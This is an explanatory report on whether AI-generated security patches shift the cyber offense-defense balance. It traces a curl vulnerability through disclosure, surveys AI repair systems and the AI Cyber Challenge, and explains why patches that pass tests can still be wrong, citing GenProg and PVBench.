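# Can AI-Written Security Patches Shift the Balance Between Cyber Attack and Defense?

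## How a software flaw gets fixed, and what a shift toward defense would mean

Large programs contain mistakes, and some are vulnerabilities, which let an attacker do something the software should not allow, such as reading private files or taking over a machine. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability. A security patch, or fix, is a change to the code meant to remove the vulnerability. Until recently, people wrote nearly all patches by hand. AI models can now find many vulnerabilities and write candidate patches for them in minutes, and some security engineers conclude that defenders will gain more from AI than attackers will.

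Writing the patch is only one step, however. Someone also has to find the flaw, report it, assess the report, test and review the fix, release it, build it into other products and install it. A patch protects a machine only once it is installed there.

### The path of one fix

curl is a free program for moving data across networks. Its core is a library, meaning code that other programs build in, and the project is open source, so anyone may read and reuse the code. Stenberg (2023), in *How I made a heap overflow in curl*, described a flaw that he, as curl's founder, had introduced himself. On February 14, 2020, he rewrote the code that connects curl to a SOCKS5 proxy, a go-between server common in company networks and in the anonymity network Tor. He wanted curl to carry on with other transfers while it waited for the proxy to answer. The new function ran again whenever more data arrived,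 and each run reset a variable that controlled whether curl or the proxy would look up the destination's address. On a slow connection, the reset could make curl copy an overlong host name into a block of memory too small to hold it. Programmers call this a heap overflow, and attackers can sometimes use one to run code of their own.

The flaw first shipped in curl 7.69.0 and stayed in the program for about three and a half years. Until someone reported it to the developers, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers. An attacker who found it in that period could have used it against any vulnerable setup, because no patch existed.

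Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed usually reports it privately to the project. A good report includes a proof-of-concept input, which shows that the vulnerability is real, for example by crashing the program. The finder then delays publication, usually by 90 days, so that the developers can prepare a fix. This is called coordinated disclosure. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, lists its running deadlines on its public *Reporting Transparency* page. One entry is for a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

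The report goes to a maintainer, a person, often unpaid, who decides what goes into an open-source project. The maintainer first triages the report, deciding whether it is true, whether it concerns security and how urgent it is. Stenberg's project rated the curl flaw "high", and he called it the worst security problem in curl for a long time. It received the number CVE-2023-38545. A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, and its number lets everyone downstream confirm that they mean the same flaw.

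Next, the maintainer writes a patch or the finder proposes one. Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a policy of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before it is reported, and the report includes a candidate patch if the company's tools have produced one. The developers rerun the proof-of-concept input, which should now do no damage, and then run the project's existing tests to check that the rest of the program still works. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so ideally a second person reads the change and considers whether the same flaw can be reached by another route and whether the fix breaks something that users rely on.

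Stenberg released the corrected version, curl 8.4.0, on October 11, 2023, with a security advisory and a full account of the mistake. The flaw was now an N-day, meaning that it had been disclosed but not yet patched everywhere. Attackers could read the same advisory as defenders and compare the old code with the new.

curl's release did nothing yet for the many products that carry their own copy of the library. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, was about to publish its release 39. In Red Hat's bug tracker, which Fedora uses, a Fedora user proposed treating the new curl as a blocker, so that Fedora 39 would not ship without it. Fedora's developers knew the hour at which the fix would appear, about 06:00 UTC, before they knew what the flaw was. They also knew that the update would not change the way other programs call curl, so it should slot in easily. Many product makers have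 a harder time. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, called the delay between a supplier's fix and its arrival in the products that depend on it the "upstream patch gap", and reported that it considerably lengthens the life of flaws in chips and their drivers.

The last step is installing the fix. A phone or browser may update itself overnight, but a hospital or bank will often test an update first, because a bad one can stop the systems it runs on. The time between a fix becoming publicly visible and its installation on a given machine is called the patch gap. Its length varies by machine, and some machines never get the fix. New patch gaps are also opening more often. Microsoft alone released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

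### Who pays

Google and Anthropic pay their own staff to find flaws in other people's software, but each project has to cover triage and review itself. curl is better off than most projects because the company wolfSSL sells commercial support for it. A notice above Stenberg's advisory email advertises this support, which comes from a team he leads. Even so, curl has few regular contributors. Stenberg (2023), in *3,000 contributors*, reported that about 40% of curl's 3,000 contributors had changed its code, and almost 65% of that group had done so only once. Product makers pay to build in the fix and test it again, and the organizations that use the products pay for their own testing and any downtime.

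AI most directly reduces the work of finding a flaw and drafting a patch. Much of the remaining work falls on people who did not choose to start the search. Anthropic accepts part of this point. It says it agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of findings, and it offers some projects free scans and free use of its models.

### A shorter timetable

AI has already begun to change the 90-day custom. The old window gave developers time to fix a privately reported flaw on the assumption that it would probably stay private. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would cut its window to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Silvanovich's reasons are that language models make attackers more likely to find the same bug during the wait and let them work out an exploit from a patch much faster than before. Project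 Zero is making the cut in stages because software companies warned that a sudden change would expose flaws they could not yet fix in time.

Anthropic is moving faster. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a disclosure window of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others, starting with reports made on or after January 1, 2027. The company says it is seeing more cases of separate parties finding the same bug.

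The two organizations disagree about how long to withhold details of a flaw once a patch exists. Project Zero used to wait up to 30 more days while users installed the fix. It has dropped that period because, in Silvanovich's view, attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, and withholding details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before it publishes full technical details. Under both policies, though, developers have a fraction of the time they used to have to fix flaws, which is realistic for a small project only if much of the work takes less effort.

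### Three meanings of the balance

The offense-defense balance is how the cost and success of attacking compare with those of defending. The term comes from the study of war, where it described how easily one state could seize another's territory. In arguments about AI and security, people use it to mean relative cost, the chance that an attack succeeds, or the total harm that attacks do, and these can change in different directions.

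Relative cost is the amount an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defense. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a standard example in which a state must invest $3 million to defeat a defender who has invested $1 million, making the balance 3:1. By this measure, AI patching would help defenders if it reduced the cost of finding and fixing a flaw by more than AI reduces the cost of finding and exploiting one. But attackers' decisions also depend on what they stand to gain. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) compares each side's benefits minus its costs. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran. By Slayton's account, the expense did not deter the attackers because they valued the target at far more than they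 spent.

The chance of success measures how often attacks work at a fixed level of spending. Suppose a gang has the same budget this year as last, but a bank now installs patches within a day instead of a month. Each attempt costs the gang as much as before, but fewer attempts work. Garfinkel and Dafoe pair this measure with the cost ratio, and their formal analysis of both is relevant to the later question of whether more investment on each side helps attackers or defenders.

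Most people outside the field care about total harm, which can rise even as defenses improve. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) gathers industry figures on threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. In data from the testing company Cobalt, the median time to resolve a serious vulnerability had fallen from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days. Yet in figures from the research firm Cyentia, a typical company was 3.7 times as likely to suffer an incident as in 2008, and the median loss per incident was about 15 times as high. Incidents had become twice as likely for small businesses but a third less likely for companies with revenue above $1 billion. These figures come from different sources with different methods, and they cannot show how much harm there would have been without faster patching. Many attacks also begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee, which patching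 code does not prevent.

The balance between attack and defense also depends on whose systems are counted. A company that patches its own servers in an afternoon may be safe while the internet as a whole is not. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a library that programs use to keep logs, affected hundreds of millions of devices. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) contrasts patching Log4j on one system, which a competent team can do, with finding and patching every copy in the world. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that people debating AI's effect on the balance describe well-equipped companies and overlook "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software and have few security staff.

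### The claim that AI favors defenders

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, has made one of the boldest cases for defenders. In April 2026 it released fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found in Firefox. Anthropic was then offering the model only to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of expert effort finding it, while defenders have to protect everything. If a machine can cheaply find every flaw that an expert could, those months of effort give attackers much less of an advantage. And since a program contains a finite number of defects, defenders could in principle find them all.

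Defenders have two further advantages. They can scan their own code before they release it, whereas an outside attacker normally has to wait for the product. And a fix, once written, protects every user who installs it. One correct patch to curl can close the same hole in every product that adopts it, protecting a vast number of machines. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, offer a precedent. People worried that fuzzers would arm attackers, and they did help attackers find flaws, but Anthropic points out that they have since become an essential tool for defenders. It expects language models to follow the same course eventually.

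Attackers can use the models too, which weakens the case that AI favors defense. Anthropic says the same improvements that made its model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. So if defenders gain an advantage, it must come from their earlier access to the code and their ability to repair many machines at once. Mozilla's argument that defects are finite also depends on keeping the supply of new ones under control. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that AI-assisted development could make programs too complex for people to understand and introduce new bugs as fast as anyone finds them.

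The security writer Bruce Schneier has made a more careful, conditional version of the claim. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on April 2, Schneier (2026) pointed to the lag between a vendor releasing a patch and a customer installing it. Defenders gain the advantage if AI can shorten that lag, by writing patches faster and more reliably and testing them on a copy of the customer's systems; otherwise attackers still have that time to exploit the flaw. Schneier was less confident that AI would patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a patch requires broader testing and a better understanding of the whole program. Later that month, responding to the Firefox results in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Schneier agreed with Mozilla on the same condition, that defenders must be able to patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

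That condition is much easier to meet for some software than for others. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), by Schneier and Barath Raghavan, expects defense to win "eventually, probably", above all on phones, browsers and major internet services, which update easily. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are harder to update, and the essay says there could be a few years of constant hacks before things settle. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by the researcher Chauvin, likewise expects AI discovery to favor defense in the long run, but predicts a rough 2026 and 2027 because patches roll out slowly. Much of the disagreement is thus about how soon defenders will benefit from their advantages, and which defenders will.

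Judging the claim requires evidence about each stage of a fix. First, are the patches correct, or do some leave the flaw reachable by another route while everyone believes it is fixed? Second, can maintainers and product makers handle patches as fast as AI produces them? Third, do the patches reach the machines that need them before an attacker does?

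## How AI systems write security patches

Automated vulnerability repair means using software to produce a candidate patch for a vulnerable program. Most current systems use a language model, which usually runs as an agent. A surrounding program lets the model open files, edit code and run commands, and feeds the results back to it. How the agent diagnoses the flaw matters a great deal, because a patch based on the wrong cause can still pass every automatic check.

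### From a crash to a candidate patch

A repair system typically starts with the program's source code, a proof-of-concept input and the project's existing tests. It also needs some account of what went wrong. For memory errors, this usually comes from a sanitizer, a tool that monitors a running program and stops it when it accesses memory it should not. The sanitizer's report gives the type of error, the line where it happened and the chain of function calls that led there. Some systems can start from a written description or a code scanner's warning instead.

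*PatchAgent* (Yu, Guo and colleagues) describes in detail one repair to WASM3, a program that runs code in a compact format called WebAssembly. One of its functions, GetOpInfo, takes the number of an instruction and returns the address of the matching entry in a table. It did not check that the number fell within the table, so a number that was too large produced an address past the table's end. The program crashed only later, when a different function used that address. By then GetOpInfo had finished running, so the sanitizer's list of calls did not include it.

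A human expert who starts at the crashing line can see that the address came from GetOpInfo, open that function and add the missing check there. Yu and colleagues gave a basic agent the same three tools the expert used, for viewing code, looking up where a name is defined and testing a patch. The agent viewed three lines around the crash and found where the program had stored the address, but it never opened GetOpInfo and instead added a check in the wrong function. The patch failed, and when the researchers restarted the agent, it wrote similar patches.

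Their full system, PatchAgent, adds ordinary software that compensates for these habits. If the model requests only a few lines of code, PatchAgent returns more. If the model looks up a variable, PatchAgent can also fetch the function that produced it. It also removes distracting symbols from the sanitizer report, corrects wrong line numbers in the model's edits, and shows the model earlier failed patches with an instruction not to repeat them. PatchAgent repaired 77% of a sample of 75 flaws. When the researchers turned off its correction of malformed requests and edits, the rate fell to 39%. Those tests used models from 2024, and newer models make fewer of these errors.

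After the model writes an edit, PatchAgent applies it, compiles the program, reruns the proof-of-concept input and runs the project's tests. It also checks for memory leaks, because models sometimes stopped a program from using freed memory by deleting the instruction that freed it. If any check fails, PatchAgent sends the error back to the model, which revises the patch or looks at more code. This repeats until a patch passes or the budget runs out.

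Most attempts at a patch fail. PatchAgent produced 33,336 bad patches in its main evaluation, of which about 45% had syntax errors, 49% did not fix the vulnerability and 6% broke an existing test. A repair took about 29 to 45 minutes, depending on the model, and checking patches took at least three-quarters of that time. The five models individually repaired between 61% and 85% of 178 real flaws, and together they repaired 92%. Running all five models on each flaw would cost about $6 per flaw.

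Yu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it passed these checks. More strictly, a patch that blocks the proof-of-concept input and passes the existing tests is only plausible, and may still be wrong. A correct patch closes every route to the vulnerability and keeps the program's intended behavior. By these definitions, PatchAgent's 92% is a rate of plausible patches.

### How a wrong diagnosis survives

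The agent usually gets the wrong idea early, when it decides which code to read. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) ran PatchAgent ten times on each flaw in a set and examined the 24 that it never patched. In nine cases, it failed to find or examine the place where the developers had made their fix. In nine more, it looked at the right line but edited code elsewhere, after a lot of unrelated material had built up in its context. In the remaining six, it stayed on the right line but wrote patches that did not compile or did not stop the crash.

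A patch in the wrong place is more dangerous when it does stop the crash, because the failure is harder to notice. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the US government's AI Cyber Challenge, identified several such patches through manual review. Some of the contest's flaws let a crafted file send a program into an endless loop. A common AI patch capped the number of repetitions. The program no longer hung and the tests passed, but the faulty logic that caused the loop was still there.

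The later steps are poorly suited to catching this. Compilation shows only that the code is valid. Rerunning the proof-of-concept input checks the patch against the same evidence that guided it, which *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) calls "oracle reuse". Most of the project's tests were written before the flaw was discovered. Developers often write new tests along with a fix, and *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these can capture where the root cause lies. A repair system working on a new flaw does not have these tests.

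The loop makes matters worse in one respect, because the agent stops searching once a patch passes the checks. It therefore has a reason to reconsider a wrong diagnosis only if the resulting patch fails.

### From templates to debuggers

Older repair tools did not use language models. Some searched through many small edits for one that passed the tests. Others applied templates, which are stock repairs such as adding a check on the size of an input. A third group, which includes ExtractFix, used logic. ExtractFix works out from a crash the condition that must hold to avoid it, traces that condition back to places where a fix could go, and inserts code to enforce it.

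The advantage of this approach is that the condition is meant to cover all inputs, not only the one that exposed the flaw. But tracing conditions through a large program can take an enormous amount of computation, and templates work poorly for complicated errors. On 28 flaws that both tools attempted, ExtractFix produced patches that passed all the checks for 16, and PatchAgent for all 28. Wang and colleagues also tried LoopRepair, a newer system that combines a language model with this sort of analysis, on their 24 difficult flaws, but its analysis engine failed to run on any of them.

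Researchers have also trained models on pairs of faulty and repaired code from past fixes. These models can learn repairs that nobody has written down as a template, but they often need someone else to locate the faulty code first. Training also costs money and needs suitable data. In the AI Cyber Challenge, two of the seven finalist teams fine-tuned open models (trained existing models further), and only one used the result in its final system. The others relied on commercial models with carefully written instructions, which Zhang and colleagues describe as more predictable and cheaper.

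One way to write patches with AI is to give a general model a fixed procedure. *Logs In, Patches Out* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) describes San2Patch, which needs only the sanitizer's report and the source code. It takes the model through four tasks: understanding the flaw, locating the fault, choosing a strategy and writing the patch. The prompts branch so that the system can explore several lines of reasoning. San2Patch repaired 79.5% of the flaws in an established test set, compared with 43% for ExtractFix. It repaired 63% of a set of 27 newer flaws. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the models may have seen fixes for the older ones during training.

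SWE-agent lets the model choose the order of its work. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) designed it for software bugs in general and mainly studied which commands an agent should have. SWE-agent shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time, prompts the model to narrow searches with more than 50 results, and rejects edits that contain certain syntax errors. With the same model, it solved 18% of 300 programming tasks, compared with 11% for an agent that had only an ordinary command line. More tools did not always help. An agent that could page through search results one by one, as a person might, often read every match until it used up its budget, and it did worse than an agent with no search tool.

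PatchAgent and San2Patch mainly reason from the crash report and the source code. A debugger can provide more information by pausing a program partway through and showing the values it is holding. *Agent That Debugs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that compares those values with the ones the program should have at that point. A mismatch gives the agent evidence about the cause that the final crash might not provide. The agent fixed 60% of the 50 test cases. *AgenticRepair* (2026) divides the investigation among three sub-agents, which collect information about the program's structure, its behavior when run and its history. A fourth then writes and tests the patch.

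Wang and colleagues' own system, Kumushi, looks for a flaw's cause by spending up to 12 hours altering the proof-of-concept input to produce related crashes. It records which functions ran each time and gives the model a ranked list of 20 to examine. On 178 flaws, Kumushi produced plausible patches for 85%, against 72% for PatchAgent. But OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, did about as well as Kumushi on the automatic checks. Security experts who compared the two systems' patches without knowing which was which preferred Kumushi's for 68 flaws and Codex's for 39, and judged 37 pairs equal. Specialized diagnosis still seems to help, although the automatic checks did not detect the difference.

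### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of these systems was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Seven teams' systems had about 143 hours to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, most written by hand and modeled on past vulnerabilities.

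According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, or 68% of all those planted, up from 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. A flaw counted as patched if the fix passed the contest's checks, which included crashing inputs found by the team and its rivals. The flaws existed only in the contest's copies of the software, so no maintainers reviewed the fixes and no users needed them.

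The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these real vulnerabilities and 11 patches for them. All 11 patches were for Java programs, and the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C, as slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* show. For three of the 11, the system had no proof-of-concept input to test its patch against. Zhang and colleagues later used the contest's database to count 25 real flaws, 12 of which the systems had patched. Both counts include patches the systems produced, whether or not maintainers accepted or released them.

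DARPA's widely quoted cost of $152 is the average for any successful task, whether that was writing a patch, finding a crashing input, judging a scanner's warning or linking related results. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in all and patched 54 different flaws, including DARPA's 11 real ones, which comes to roughly $6,600 per flaw. This overstates the cost of patching alone, because it includes the search for flaws and the work that several teams duplicated.

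Zhang and colleagues separately measured the cost of patching a flaw that is already known. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, an input that triggered a crash for each planted flaw and let it try three times. It produced valid patches for 33 of the 63 flaws, and the model cost less than $120 in total. Checking the patches from Claude Code and one other simple agent by hand took two person-weeks, which is far more expensive than running the model.

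All seven teams used a version of the same repair loop, but their designs differed. Team Atlanta, the winner, ran eight patching agents, including an off-the-shelf copy of SWE-agent, and stopped when one produced a valid patch. Trail of Bits, a security company that came second, split the work among specialized agents and used cheaper models. Four teams gave the diagnosis to a separate component so that the model did not have to explain the flaw and repair it in one step. Two ran a fuzzer on the patched program to look for crashes that the patch had missed.

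The final ranking is a poor guide to which design writes the best patches. Team Atlanta built most of its lead after close rivals' systems had stopped working. 42-b3yond-6ug, whose members included some of PatchAgent's creators, scored almost nothing for patches because of a bug in the software that submitted them. Between 23% and 100% of each team's submitted patches were accurate, and the lowest figures came largely from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Some planted flaws were also unrealistically easy, including a few backdoors that carried a telltale label and only had to be deleted.

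### Patches for software in use

Google DeepMind's CodeMender has worked on real flaws from the start. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, October 2025) reports that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. The agent has a debugger, a fuzzer and several tools for analyzing code, and a second model compares the old and new versions to check for unintended changes. In one case the crash report showed a heap overflow, the same type of error as the curl flaw, but CodeMender traced the cause to how the program tracked nested elements in an XML file, and the final patch changed only a few lines.

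The 72 patches are those that the projects had accepted into their code. Human researchers at Google reviewed every patch before sending it, so the total reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers, and excludes patches the reviewers rejected. Google has since turned CodeMender into a commercial service, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* still gave 72 as the total from the research phase.

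In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that runs fuzzers on open-source programs. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ project, CodeMender can attach a patch to the private report. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that the system first confirms that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. Google's engineers also review the patches, but only temporarily, while the service is in beta. If they stop, the project's maintainer will be the first person to read the patch. Projects can opt out, and Google sends nothing to those that prohibit AI-written code. The announcement did not include the number of patches sent or accepted.

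OpenAI introduced Aardvark, an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, in October 2025. Its successor, Codex Security, was released as a preview in March 2026 and became part of Daybreak, a wider security program that OpenAI launched in May. According to Gizmodo's *Daybreak, OpenAI's Answer to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Has Arrived*, Codex Security first builds a "threat model" of the software, which sets out what the system does, whom it trusts and where it is likely to be vulnerable. It then uses this model to guide its search through the code.

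The most informative figures come from Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak devoted to open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 65 projects under review, 1,885 issues identified, 661 patches produced and 458 accepted by maintainers. An earlier version of the page listed 41 projects, 858 issues, 263 patches and 143 acceptances, so the accepted share of patches rose from 54% to 69%. Some of the remaining patches may still be waiting for review rather than rejected. Acceptance also does not mean that a project has released the fix or that anyone has installed it.

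Only about a third of the issues had a patch. Some issues may have been false or harmless, since the page describes them as findings that still need validation. People also do much of the work. Engineers from Trail of Bits worked full-time with OpenAI's models on the first 19 projects, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* announcement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that a human security engineer reviews each finding before a maintainer sees it. The 458 accepted patches are therefore good evidence that experts with AI can produce fixes that maintainers want, but weaker evidence about what the models could do without the experts.

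Anthropic's product started as Claude Code Security, a limited preview for business customers and open-source maintainers. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (February 2026) describes how Claude reads a customer's code, traces how data moves through it and then tries to disprove its own findings. Each surviving finding appears on a dashboard with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested patch. A developer must approve any change to the code. The tool later moved to beta as Claude Security, according to a headline collected in Feedbagel's *OpenAI launches Daybreak, an AI security initiative*.

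Anthropic also announced in February that its team had used Claude to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. At the time, the company was still working with the maintainers to triage and disclose them.

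## Why a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

Most repair systems stop at the first plausible patch, meaning one that prevents the known crash and passes the existing tests. Such a patch may still leave the flaw exploitable or break something users rely on.

Researchers measure how often this happens with the false discovery rate, which is the share of passing patches that are wrong. If a system makes 100 attempts, and 60 pass the tests but 24 of those are wrong, its false discovery rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%. The rate excludes the 40 attempts that failed the tests, which hardly matter to a defender because they waste only computing time. The 24 wrong patches matter more because they reach a maintainer looking like fixes.

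### What tests leave out

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that any finite set of tests samples only part of what a program should do. The rest may be in the documentation or in the developers' heads, and some of it has never been decided. Some tests check only that the program finished without an error, not that its output was right.

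Human developers can manage with incomplete tests because they know what the program is for and want it to work. An automatic system that searches for any patch that passes the tests will sometimes find one that does not fix the underlying fault, a problem researchers call test overfitting.

Exploits are much easier to check than patches. A single successful run proves that an exploit works, even if nobody understands why. A patch is correct only if no possible input triggers the flaw and every legitimate input still gives the right result. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs (about 3 followed by 38 zeros), and no test suite can run more than a tiny fraction of them.

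This asymmetry favors attackers when both sides automate. An attacker can let a model make thousands of attempts and keep whatever works. If a defender does the same with patches, each extra attempt could produce a good fix or a bad one that passes the tests. However, a defender needs only one failing input to show that a patch is wrong. Fuzzers can look for such inputs, and a mathematical proof can in principle cover every possible input, but most published success rates for AI patches are based on the crashing input and the existing tests.

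### GenProg and the patches that deleted code

Researchers ran into this problem well before language models could write patches. GenProg, an automated repair tool, made many small changes to a program and favored the variants that passed more tests. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for only two of the 105 defects.

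Some wrong patches passed because the software used to test them was faulty. Most of the test scripts for libtiff, an image library, checked only whether the program reported a normal exit. For PHP, a programming language behind many websites, the script that judged each patch ran on the patched copy of PHP. A patch that broke PHP badly enough could crash the script, and the crash counted as a pass. When Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly, only 110 of GenProg's 414 reported patches passed.

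Of those 110 patches, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of code or leaving a function early. Often only one test used the broken feature, so a patch could remove the feature and still pass every test. In libtiff, GenProg removed a faulty safety check, which reopened an old vulnerability, CVE-2006-2025, that let a remote attacker run code. Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for two.

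Better tests only eliminated GenProg's wrong patches, because it could not write correct ones. After Qi and colleagues fixed the testing setup and added tests that exposed the wrong patches, GenProg found a few new wrong ones. Once they added tests for those too, it found nothing. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied two later tools that could make a richer set of changes. Plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Because the tools accepted an early plausible patch, widening the search further could leave them with fewer correct repairs.

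People overfit to tests too. In another 2015 experiment, described by Wu and colleagues, Smith and colleagues had tools repair small programs using one set of tests, then graded the patches with a separate set. Some of the tools' patches passed the first set but failed the second, and so did some patches by novice programmers. More thorough tests led to better patches.

### What language models changed

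Language models can write the new logic that GenProg could not, and they have been trained on enough code to reproduce the usual fix for a given kind of error. Their wrong patches are therefore harder to spot than a deleted feature. Yu and colleagues, in the study of patch validation mentioned earlier, suspect that this training on usual fixes is part of the problem. When a program crashes because a value is missing, the standard repair is to check for the missing value just before using it, which stops the crash even if the value should never have been missing.

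Agents can also write their own tests, but a model that misunderstands a bug may build the same misunderstanding into the test. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that used AI-written tests to check patches for 449 ordinary programming tasks. Of the 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed, 50 failed other tests that the researchers had held back. After the system revised its patches using the results of the AI-written tests, 251 passed, but 64 of those failed the held-back tests. The revisions increased the number of patches that passed both sets of tests by eight, and the number that passed only the AI-written tests by 14. The older GPT-4o showed the same pattern.

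### A crash in PHP

Yu and colleagues examine one wrong patch in detail. PHP has a function called range() that lists the values from one input to another. Given 1 and 5, it returns the numbers from 1 to 5, and given two letters, it returns the letters between them. It also accepts inputs of different types. According to a PHP design proposal, if one input is a digit written as text, such as '0', PHP reads both as numbers. So range(9.9, '0') is a legitimate call that should count down from 9.9 in steps of one, but in the faulty version it crashed.

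The cause was a shortcut in how the function tells numbers from text. It gives each input a label: 5 for a decimal number, 6 for ordinary text, and 7 for a digit written as text, which could be meant either way. To spot a mixture, the code added the two labels and checked whether the sum was below 12, twice the label for text. The labels for a decimal number and ordinary text add up to 11, so the check caught that mixture. But the labels for a decimal number and a text digit add up to 12, the same as for two pieces of text. The function therefore treated 9.9 as text, an error called type confusion, and crashed when it tried to read characters from a place in memory that held none.

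PHP's developers replaced the sum with a check for whether either label is below 6. If so, at least one input is a number, and the function handles both as numbers. The AI patch kept the faulty sum and added two checks further down, just before the code that reads the characters. Each check stops the program with an error message if an input is not text. This prevents the crash, but range(9.9, '0') now produces an error instead of a list, so a website that relied on that list would break.

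Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests. The developers' fix also came with a new test that runs `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the result with the ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The developers' patch passes this test, but the AI patch fails it. The test uses much the same input as the original crash report, but it checks for the right answer instead of only looking for a crash, as the usual check does.

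### PVBench

To find out how common such patches are, Yu and colleagues collected 209 past vulnerabilities from 20 open-source C and C++ projects into a test set called PVBench. The projects include PHP, the standard version of Python, and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each vulnerability comes with an input that crashes the program, the tests that existed before the fix, and at least one new test the developers wrote for it. They left out fixes that also changed what the program was meant to do, since no repair system could guess a new feature.

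PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent each tried to fix the flaws with two models from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each pairing of system and model made five attempts at every flaw, or 1,045 attempts per pairing. Patches that passed the standard checks were then run against the developers' new tests.

| System | Model | Attempts that passed the standard checks | Attempts that also passed the developers' new tests | False discovery rate |
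|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.5% | 50.1% | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.3% | 20.7% | 49.8% |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.0% | 19.6% | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 41.3% |
| All | Both | 47.1% | 27.1% | 42.3% |

Of the 2,952 patches that passed the standard checks, 1,250 failed the new tests. PatchAgent produced far more good patches than the other tools, but its false discovery rate was close to the average. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, 32%. It produced almost as many good patches as San2Patch did with the same model, but fewer than half as many wrong ones. Some of the people who ran this study also built PatchAgent, so they had no motive to exaggerate its false discovery rate.

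The results depended heavily on the flaw. For 31% of the flaws, every patch that passed the standard checks also passed the new tests. For another 28%, at least one patch passed the standard checks, but none of the 30 attempts produced one that also passed the new tests. In those cases, trying again or asking another model would not have helped, and agreement among several systems that the flaw was fixed would have been misleading. Missing-value crashes were among the flaws most often patched wrongly, perhaps because the standard repair is so easy to apply. The systems struggled most with failed assertions, where a program deliberately stops because something supposedly impossible has happened, but the patches they did produce for these were more likely than most to be right.

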